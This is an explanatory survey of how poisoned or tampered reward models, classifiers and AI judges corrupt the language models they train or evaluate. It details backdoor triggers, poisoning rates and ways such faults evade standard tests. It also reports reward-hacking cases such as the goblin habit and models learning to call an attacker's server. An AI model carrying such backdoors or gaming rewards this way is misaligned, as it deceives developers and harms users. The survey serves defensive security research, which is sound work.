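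A more drastic fault occurred in an early experiment in training language models on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a routine rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the training program treated the worst answers as the best. The rewrite also reversed a penalty that normally keeps the model's writing close to natural language. The first error alone would probably have made the model produce gibberish. With both errors, it produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the team's own standard, a result that a saboteur might have wanted.

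A user who sees only the scores can't tell an accident from an attack. The pattern of errors offers a clue, because accidents such as swapped labels usually affect many ordinary inputs, while a planted fault may appear only with a rare trigger. But an attacker could choose a crude change that looks like a mistake. The files' history may help more if it shows who made the change and when.

A label list that looks wrong can also be correct. In *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset*, a user reported that a classifier's label list contradicted the dataset for its task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the model, 0 meant "contradiction" and 2 meant "entailment", while the dataset had these reversed. According to the reply, the developers had trained the model with the model's own label order. Changing the list to match the dataset would have made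 a working classifier report contradictions as entailments.

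## What a corrupted reward model does to the model it trains

A wrong score does harm only once a training program uses it to update the policy. How much the policy changes depends on the size of the error and on what the policy was already likely to write.

### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, the policy begins as a copy of an existing language model. Training pays it for high scores and charges it for moving away from that starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper with the reversed reward, gives the quantity to maximise as

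expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average of log(π / ρ) over the answers the policy writes, where π is the policy's probability for an answer and ρ is the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the reward. When the OpenAI team left this penalty out, the policy earned high scores by writing strings of disconnected words.

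For a prompt x, the best possible policy gives each answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r is the score and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

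Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt multiplies every numerator by the same factor, which cancels out. Tampering can therefore affect the policy only if it changes the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

Suppose two answers deserve equal reward and the starting model writes them 90% and 10% of the time. If the reward model scores both correctly, the optimal trained model keeps those shares. If it scores the second answer 1 point too high, that answer's odds grow by a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, and the second answer's share rises from 10% to 45%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the share exceeds 99.9%. The effect is the same whether the extra point comes from an attacker, a careless annotator or a software bug.

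The table repeats the calculation for a much rarer answer.

| β | Final share of an answer that started at 10% | Final share of an answer that started at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.03 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Small values of β are realistic. The OpenAI team used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. It also rescaled its reward model to give the starting model's answers scores with a standard deviation of 1, so a one-point error is large but not absurd.

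### Why training may stop short

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers from the policy, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones slightly more likely, so it can't reinforce an answer the policy never produces. The OpenAI team's main runs covered two million answers. A kind of answer with a starting probability of one in a million would have appeared about twice in that many, ignoring any change in its probability during training.

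The team measured the shortfall in a test where it knew the true reward and could estimate the optimum. A "significant gap from optimality" remained after two million answers, but more training largely closed it. A short run may therefore hide a fault that a longer run with the same reward model would reveal.

Some runs also limit the total divergence by adjusting β as training proceeds. Raising an answer's probability from p to certainty requires a divergence of log(1/p), which is 2.3 for an answer that began at 10%. The team aimed for divergences of 6 and 10 in two of its tasks. A divergence of 10 is enough to make an answer certain if it began at about one in 22,000, but not if it was much rarer.

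The policy should therefore pick up an error easily if the error favours something the policy already does fairly often, but the error may have little effect if the policy almost never does it, even if the scores are badly wrong.

### BadGPT

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the case closest to a hostile download, in which an attacker supplies the reward model and a victim trains with it. The model being trained was GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, and the reward model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier. In place of human preferences, the team used 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by poisoning 10% of the reward model's training data.

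The backdoored reward model was 92.47% accurate on ordinary reviews, compared with 92.72% for a clean one. It gave the attacker's verdict on 97.23% of reviews with the trigger. After reinforcement learning, the policy gave the attacker's answer on 98.37% of triggered prompts. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 92.64%, about one percentage point below that of a policy trained with a clean reward model.

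The policy picked up the reward model's fault almost completely, but the task made this easy. In the published examples, the policy only had to label a review positive or negative, and it presumably gave both words a sizeable probability from the start. The poster describes a single experiment and leaves larger models to future work.

The attacker in *BadGPT* also controlled more than the reward model, because the prompts used in reinforcement learning contained the trigger. Someone who only publishes a reward model on a hub doesn't choose those prompts. If the trigger never appears in them or in the policy's answers, the backdoored reward model gives normal scores throughout training, and the backdoor doesn't affect the policy.

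An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that ordinary prompts are likely to contain. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can respond to a kind of message, such as violent requests written in anger, and that it also works on angry wording absent from the training data. A general bias with no trigger would also reach the policy, but ordinary tests would be more likely to expose it.

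### Poisoned preferences and the 5% threshold

In the best-known experiments, researchers corrupt the data a reward model learns from. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest annotator who adds a secret trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants a policy that complies with any harmful request when the trigger is present and behaves safely otherwise.

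The simulation used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights and a public set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the safer answer the higher score.

| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
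| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut accuracy on triggered text from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard test would not have revealed the poisoning.

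The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with the poisoned 7B reward models and compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared in the policy only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model, though 3% was enough if training went through the prompts twice or if the attacker poisoned only conversations about one topic, in this case murder. Both sizes of policy became vulnerable at about the same share of poisoned data.

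The accuracy figures help explain the difference. A reward model that is right 44% of the time is close to guessing, so on triggered prompts it has mostly stopped favouring safe answers but doesn't consistently favour harmful ones. With 5% of the data poisoned, it scores the harmful answer higher in more than 70% of pairs, and the gaps between the scores are wider. The poisoned share also affects both stages of training in this design, because reinforcement learning reuses the same prompts. At 0.5%, only about one training prompt in 200 would contain the trigger.

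The 5% figure is a poor guide to how dangerous a downloaded reward model is. It applies to an annotator who contributes a small part of someone else's data. A dishonest publisher can poison as much of the reward model's data as it likes, so it can easily produce a model that is confidently wrong. However, it can't control how often the trigger appears in the user's prompts.

### RankPoison

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RankPoison, a method that tries to make a policy write longer answers, which cost more because companies commonly charge by the token. The attacker only reverses some of the choices between existing answers, without writing prompts or adding text. RankPoison picks pairs in which a reversal favours the longer answer and affects the reward model's judgement of safety as little as possible.

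The team reversed 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on the altered data and used it to train a policy based on LLaMA-7B. For comparison, they reversed labels chosen at random from the pairs in which the longer answer had not been preferred.

| | Clean data | Random reversals | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
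| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Policy's answers that an outside classifier calls harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

A fairly small change in the reward model led to a large one in the policy. Poisoning removed the reward model's tendency to favour short answers without making it favour long ones overall, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer on average. Length may be an especially easy target, since a policy's answers already vary in length and training can extend them a few words at a time.

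Wang and colleagues describe the policy's safety as well preserved, but its share of harmful answers rose by a third. Their description is fair only for the reward model, whose accuracy fell by one point. Random reversals nearly doubled the policy's share of harmful answers while barely changing the reward model's safety accuracy. Checking the reward model on test pairs would have missed both increases.

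In a second version, the trigger was a particular common word at the start of a question. The policy wrote a longer answer than the clean policy did for 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of the others.

### Later tests of poisoned rewards

Later research suggests that poisoning the reward model's data may be less effective by itself than the 2023 results implied. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and used the same Anthropic data for preference training. They poisoned the supervised stage, in which a model learns from example answers, and the later training of the reward model, first separately and then together.

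Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the supervised stage gave the starting model a backdoor that produced harmful answers to more than 90% of triggered prompts. PPO with a clean reward model then brought that rate close to zero. In a comparison on Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had little effect when the starting model was clean. When both the supervised data and the reward model's data were poisoned, the backdoor survived in the final policy.

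This fits the formula, because a clean starting model almost never complies with a harmful request, so the reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Poisoning the supervised stage makes harmful answers more likely at the start, and the policy then produces enough of them for the wrong scores to affect its training.

The result is hard to reconcile with the 5% threshold that Rando and Tramèr found. For simplicity, they also included the poisoned data in the supervised stage, although they state that the attack works without this step. Their models were older and may have refused less firmly from the start. Until both experiments are repeated on the same models, it is safer to treat the 5% figure as the result of one set-up.

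Other recent studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Their results vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which 0.5% poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor, while Sanderson and colleagues needed 2% for complete success when they poisoned only the DPO stage. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained on as much as 10% poisoned data learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but this carried over only partly into what they wrote. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 which found that an attacker may need to add a large number of false pairs.

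These studies are more relevant to downloaded datasets than to downloaded reward models, but they show that a model can rank answers wrongly and still seldom write the wrong ones. Rando and Tramèr saw the same difference between their reward models and policies.

### Two accidents

Accidents provide evidence from real development work, where no experimenter was trying to make an attack succeed. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward. This in effect changed exp(r/β) in the formula to exp(−r/β), so the answers with the lowest scores gained the most probability.

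Human annotators had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, even when the passage opened innocently. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests letting any annotator halt a training run, as Toyota workers can halt a production line.

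The bug reversed every score, and anyone who read the output could see the effect. The second accident involved a much smaller error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The problem grew worse with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" to a reward for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. Nobody had intended this. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

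*Alignment Tampering* points out that a preference comparison records which answer is better but not why, which can produce this kind of error. If raters prefer playful answers, and those answers also happen to mention goblins, a reward model trained on the comparisons may learn to reward mentions of goblins. OpenAI does not say whether its Nerdy reward came from a model trained in this way.

The habit also spread to samples where the reward did not apply. During training, creature words increased by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI then found many such words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, because some of those answers had come from earlier models. This means one reward could affect a later model that never received it directly.

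OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures. The investigation had started the previous November, with full access to the rewards, the data and the training records. A team that had downloaded its reward model would have had less information, and an attacker would probably choose a less conspicuous habit than talking about goblins.

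### When a program gives the reward

Replacing the reward model with a rule-based check removes both the preference labels and the weights, so an attacker can no longer corrupt either. Developers often combine such checks with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the training program compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

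Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It strongly reinforces a rare success. If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4.

The division also means that the scale of the rewards within a group doesn't matter. If the correct answer earned 0.01 instead of 1, its advantage would be the same. Developers can also use GRPO with reward models. A tiny planted preference could then have a large effect whenever the answers would otherwise tie, but in most groups other differences between the scores would outweigh it.

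A checker that works correctly can still reward bad behaviour if an attacker controls the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming. Each poisoned prompt joined an ordinary problem to a harmful request so that the model usually lost the reward for the problem if it refused. The checker graded only the answer to the problem, and it did so correctly.

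The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers with trigger, clean training | Harmful answers with trigger, poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
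| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

The poisoned models were as good at mathematics as the clean ones, and about as safe when the trigger was absent. Guo and colleagues put the average rise in harmful answers at 73%, but across their three subjects the average rate rose from about 15% to 69%, or 54 percentage points. The attack is particularly relevant to downloaded training environments, which often supply both the tasks and the checker. A user who reads the checker's code and finds it sound has still not examined the tasks, which also determine the rewards.

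### Clean rewards and a tainted starting model

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor even when the prompts and rewards are both clean. They poisoned the supervised stage of training for Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally send a user's question to an attacker's server, then use the reply in their answer.

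Before reinforcement learning, the models called the server at most 0.2% of the time, rarely enough that a routine check could miss it. The server gave correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than answering without it. After ordinary GRPO, the models called it on 40–98% of training prompts and 13–30% of new ones. In one run, Qwen3-8B made no calls in the first 144 training steps but was calling the server almost every time by step 300.

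The attack works only if the training environment allows internet access, the attacker's server stays available, and the planted behaviour is common enough at the start. At a lower poisoning rate of 2%, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify the behaviour.

While the attack is running, the attacker sees the developer's training prompts and can also teach the policy a bias. When the server's replies included advertising for a brand of 3D printer, the share of test questions on which Qwen3-8B recommended that brand rose from 7% to 68%, even though the questions did not involve the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the advertising, so the attack failed to teach it the bias.

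Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that looks for harmful content, was little help in finding the problem. It flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, none of them for contacting the server. A language model asked to audit a sample flagged 22 answers, one of which was a real case.

This is consistent with Sanderson and colleagues' finding that clean training suppressed a planted backdoor, because the two behaviours were rewarded differently. A clean reward model gives harmful answers low scores, so training suppresses them. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a correct one obtained from an attacker's server, so training makes calls to that server more common. A corrupted reward model can make harmful answers more common too, by rewarding behaviour that a clean one would penalise.

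### The missing experiment

Nearly all these studies start from corrupted data or a corrupted starting model. A user who downloads a reward model faces a different risk, that someone may have altered the model after it was trained. *Fox in the Henhouse* does examine downloads in reinforcement learning, but the hostile downloads are ready-made agents that a developer's agent practises against, and they do damage through their actions.

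Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with two reward models that Skywork had trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs about either medicine or finance, with plausible but harmful advice marked as the better answer. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model and covering eight subjects.

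The original Llama-based model never scored the harmful advice higher. It did so in 87.6% of pairs after the medical fine-tuning and in 97.6% after the financial fine-tuning. The change extended to subjects such as law, careers and home safety. A third version, fine-tuned to favour politer medical answers, scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of pairs, so most of the effect came from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

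On RewardBench 2, the altered Llama-based models scored 79.0 and 78.5, down from 83.8. Both still beat Skywork's unaltered Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. A user choosing by leaderboard score could have picked an altered model over an unaltered one.

The new preference did not cover every kind of harm. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the altered models scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% and 37% of pairs. They still ranked safe answers first on most of RewardBench 2's safety questions.

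Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with either model, and they describe the risk to the supply chain as "inferred rather than demonstrated". After the medical fine-tuning, harmful advice scored 2.6 points higher than sound advice on average. According to the formula, a gap of that size at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the harmful answer by more than a hundred billion. But a policy that almost never gives harmful advice might not produce enough of it for training to reinforce it. Puri and Prakash cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which rewards from a language-model grader made policies misbehave more widely, after a short supervised warm-up had overcome this problem.

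*BadGPT* traced a fault from a backdoored reward model into the policy trained with it, but used small models and a trivial task. Puri and Prakash altered modern reward models but did not use them for reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that alters a current reward model, gives it to a team that trains a current policy on its own prompts, and measures how much of the fault the policy learns.

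## What a corrupted classifier or judge does to data, tests and releases

A corrupted reward model changes a policy by reinforcing the wrong answers. A corrupted classifier or judge can do damage without altering any document or model, because it usually acts by selecting among those that already exist. A classifier determines which documents enter the training data and which replies reach a user, and a judge determines which of two models wins a comparison.

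Mistakes in selection are easy to overlook because people seldom check what a filter rejected. For example, the recruitment company Jack & Jill uses Jev, a commercial model that makes quick decisions about text, to score 6,000 candidates for each job. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the top 2,000 go to a second model for closer review. The second model can correct mistakes about those candidates, but it never receives the other 4,000.

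### A document's path through a filter

Filters for training data work in the same way on a larger scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining data. In the pipeline that *Xuanwu* (2026) describes, a safety model removes about 17.2% of what the developers call high-risk dynamic data. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that developers graded documents for quality with ready-made and custom classifiers and kept only the top grade.

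Large developers seldom explain their filters in detail, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) documented one thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon, and used a public set of fairly harmless test questions as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

Suppose a virology paper is among the roughly 89 million documents intended for the last stage of pretraining, when the model learns from higher-quality text. A program first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. The 90.64% of documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. The virology paper contains several, so it is among the remaining 9.36%, about 8.3 million documents, that the program sends to a classifier.

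The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small public language model. It reads a document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains unwanted material. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the pipeline drops the whole document. It dropped 4.96% of the documents, or about 4.4 million, and returned the other flagged documents to the training data.

The keyword list limits what a corrupted classifier could do here, because the classifier receives only the documents that the list flags. It couldn't discard a cookery article, which would never be flagged, but it could readmit almost any unwanted paper. In tests, the list caught about 98% of unwanted documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, so the classifier is used to determine which flagged documents are removed.

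A team that distrusts its classifier could drop every flagged document instead. When O'Brien and colleagues tried this, they lost nearly twice as many documents from the last stage, and the model averaged 55.5% on general-knowledge tests, compared with 57.9% when the classifier reviewed that stage. This fallback sacrifices fairly little for subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. It would work less well for threats or insults, which can use ordinary words.

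The threshold matters as much as the classifier. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the pipeline dropped only 2.02% of the documents, about 2.6 million fewer. A classifier whose raw scores were all about 4.5 too low would let through the same extra documents at the 0.0105 threshold, because σ, the function that turns a raw score into a probability, gives 0.0105 for a raw score of about −4.5 and 0.5 for a raw score of 0. A test of ranking alone would miss this fault, as it would miss a uniform shift in a reward model's scores.

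### How an average hides a narrow fault

A fault can also affect only one subject. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 unwanted documents and catches 95% of them, or 9,500. Someone then alters it to miss all 200 documents on one subject and treat the rest as before. The original filter would have caught about 190 of those 200, so the altered one catches about 9,310. Its overall detection rate falls only to about 93.1%, although its rate for that subject falls from about 95% to zero.

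A developer could easily mistake this drop of 1.9 percentage points for chance, because luck alone typically moves the result of a test on 500 randomly chosen unwanted documents by about one point in either direction.

The training data change much more than the average shows. The total number of unwanted documents that get through rises from 500 to 690, but the number on the chosen subject rises from 10 to 200, or from 2% to 29% of the total.

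The harm from those 200 documents depends on their content. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a small subset of their training documents, while general tendencies such as rudeness do not depend on precise knowledge. They point out that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to attack. If they are right, a classifier that misses documents on one technical subject could do more harm than one that misses the same number of abusive comments.

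A developer might also use the same classifier to guard the finished model. The blind spot would then let the documents into training and, later, the model's answers on that subject through to users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, warns that a classifier that can't identify content in production won't find it during development either. It suggests running a small classifier such as LlamaGuard on the live system and a larger one such as ShieldGemma on stored data. This is meant to improve accuracy, but classifiers from two publishers are also less likely to share a planted fault.

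### BadJudge and three levels of access

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls both an AI judge and one of the models it grades. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes the judge give high marks to answers containing a trigger, and trains the model to put that trigger in every answer. The attacker might publish the judge on a hub and then enter the model in a ranking that relies on that judge.

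The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training data in the main tests. The attacker's model, based on Llama 3 8B, answered 80 questions poorly. GPT-4o-mini, which served as an independent judge, gave its answers an average score of about 1.6.

The table shows the results when the trigger was a rare word.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker controls | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Answers given the top score by the poisoned judge |
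|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: plants text on the web | The text of the examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial: works as an annotator | The text and its scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Full: publishes altered weights | The text, the scores and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The attack also worked with two less conspicuous triggers at full access, the level relevant to a downloaded judge. A writing style raised the average score to 4.0, and a sentence structure raised it to 4.71. At minimal access, neither raised the score, so the 20% score inflation that the abstract reports for web poisoning applies only to the rare-word trigger.

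The study is best known for finding that poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. The main text reports a rise from 1.4 to 4.6 when the attacker has full access, but the detailed results in the appendix show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, which is little more than double. The appendix also shows that the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell by half, from 45% to 22.5%, while the main text reports a drop of about five points. The attack clearly works with very little poisoned data, but it is less certain that it would go unnoticed.

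The clean judge in the main tests agreed with GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time. A user with such a weak judge would be unlikely to notice a moderate decline.

Tong and colleagues also poisoned a judge that picks the better of two answers. This kind of judge was much harder to corrupt without obvious signs. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, their model beat Google's Gemma 9B in 95% of comparisons, up from 22.5%, but the judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 78.75% to 53.8%, close to guessing. The other two triggers made the attacker's model win less often than before.

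### A guard and a document ranker

The team then tried the method on a safety classifier, a version of Llama Guard with about 1 billion weights. After they poisoned 10% of its training data, it labelled 82.9% of unsafe prompts with the trigger as safe (the abstract gives 89%), while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. Before the poisoning, it had labelled 45% of the unsafe prompts with the trigger as safe, so the backdoor added about 38 percentage points to an already high error rate.

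The last target was a reranker, a model that sorts search results before a language model reads them to write an answer. The team added a one-word trigger to 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages. In a test with 6,980 queries, the poisoned reranker put the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a clean reranker. An attacker could therefore control what the language model reads first, and perhaps its answer, without changing the language model.

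### Repair by merging models

Tong and colleagues recommend repairing a judge by merging, which means averaging its weights with those of another judge fine-tuned from the same base model:

merged weights = α × weights of judge A + (1 − α) × weights of judge B.

The merge used an α of 0.5, which averages the two judges' weights. Each judge's weights are the base model's weights plus the changes from fine-tuning, so the merged judge keeps half of each set of changes. Abilities that both judges learned can survive because both halves contribute to them, but a backdoor in only one judge is diluted.

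Merging two poisoned judges, one that gives scores and one that picks winners, was a harder test of the repair. For scoring, it worked well against the full-access attack. The share of the attacker's answers with the top score fell from 93.8% to zero, and their average score fell from 4.90 to 1.62. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers rose from 45% to 53.8%.

When the judge picked winners, the attacker's model still won 58.8% of comparisons after merging, compared with 22.5% before the poisoning. In the minimal-access case, merging raised its win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. The abstract's claim that merging reduces the attack's success to near zero therefore holds only for scoring.

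Averaging the weights takes very little computation, but it can damage a judge. In the minimal-access scoring test, it cut agreement on ordinary answers from 55% to 35%. The user also needs a second judge built on the same base model, preferably from an unrelated publisher. An attacker may also anticipate the repair. *BadMerging*, a 2024 paper that Tong and colleagues cite, is about backdoor attacks against merging.

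Fine-tuning the poisoned scoring judge on clean data reduced the full-access attack's success rate to 6.25%. This requires data that the user trusts, and it lowered agreement on ordinary answers from 45% to 35%. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt was much less effective, and the attack still succeeded 75% of the time.

### Downloadable decision models

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, belongs to a newer kind of component that gives verdicts without explanation. A developer supplies text and a question, and Jev picks an option from a list, estimates the probability that a statement is true, or gives a score on a scale. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) lists among its uses judging other models' output and detecting attempts to get around their safety rules.

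In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) prefers the name "decision models" and points out that a bare number could hide all kinds of bias. Like a reward model's score, the number comes with no written reasoning to check for signs of tampering.

Jev is an online service, but within a week of its release other developers were building versions of it on public language models. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what a dishonest publisher could do with such a model. They used NanoJev, which is based on Eve-RLCD, a model downloaded more than 900 times from Hugging Face in the month before the study. They could not train the official Jev, so they did not plant a backdoor in it.

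The researchers fine-tuned NanoJev on 1,000 examples of three customer-support tasks. The backdoor was meant to send any request containing the trigger to the billing team, whatever the request was about. The researchers planted it in two ways, by supervised training on wrong labels and by reinforcement learning that treated the attacker's answer as correct.

| Training method and trigger | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 10% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 10% poisoned |
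|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, rare word | 76.1% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Supervised, familiar name | 89.0% | 100% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, rare word | 82.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, familiar name | 98.2% | 100% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on clean inputs was 84.0%, lower than that of every backdoored version, so a user comparing the available versions would have preferred a backdoored one. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to training on the three tasks. They did not report results for a model fine-tuned on clean data, which would have shown whether the backdoor reduced accuracy.

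The test had only 75 clean examples for the targeted task, so differences of a few points mean little. The task was also routing support requests, not safety. On most of the team's tests of detecting attacks on language models, the untampered NanoJev did little better than guessing, and few people would choose it as a guard. The Llama Guard experiment is therefore better evidence about safety classifiers.

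Some systems use a decision model as the first of several judges. In one design, which Wang and colleagues cite, the system accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. If a backdoored model were confidently wrong, its verdict would not reach the stronger judge. The study does not report how confident NanoJev was when the trigger was present.

### Which damage a developer can undo

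A developer who kept the original data can correct a filter's fault by filtering again. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. The gap in machine time was smaller, perhaps because the processors were idle for part of the filtering run. That run occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training.

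Repairing a model that has already learned from the badly filtered data takes more work. If the fault affected only the last stage of pretraining, the developer can restart from a copy saved before that stage and repeat 50 billion tokens of training instead of all 550 billion. If it affected earlier data, the developer may have to retrain the model from the beginning.

It is easier to teach a model material that a filter wrongly removed than to take out material that the filter wrongly admitted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that a developer can train missing content back into a model fairly efficiently, without starting from scratch. Methods for suppressing knowledge after training are less dependable. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred or fewer steps of further fine-tuning can consistently undo existing methods.

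Replacing a bad reward model doesn't repair a policy already trained with it. The developer has to go back to a version of the policy saved before reinforcement learning and repeat that stage with a sound reward model.

A corrupted judge in a safety test doesn't change the tested model, and the developer can easily rerun the test. But a false pass can lead the developer to release an unsafe model before discovering the error. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, although it can't take back the answers users have already received. If the company has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which O'Brien and colleagues quote, states that there is then "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

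## Signatures and provenance records

Checking a scorer's files before loading them takes far less work than repeating training that a tampered scorer has spoiled. A digital signature lets a user confirm that a particular person or organisation approved exactly those files. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs the files were made.

### From a folder of files to a signature

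Signing begins with a hash function, which computes a file's digest. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces a digest of 64 characters. The digest of a file containing only the character 0 begins with 5feceb66, while the digest of a file containing only the character 1 begins with 6b86b273. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so matching digests are strong evidence that the files are identical.

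Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how an open-source tool signs a model. The tool computes a digest for every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and digest in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the publisher should know. The tool saves the manifest and signature in one file, which the publisher uploads with the model. In the repository of IBM's language model *granite-4.1-8b*, this file takes up 11.1 kB out of 17.6 GB.

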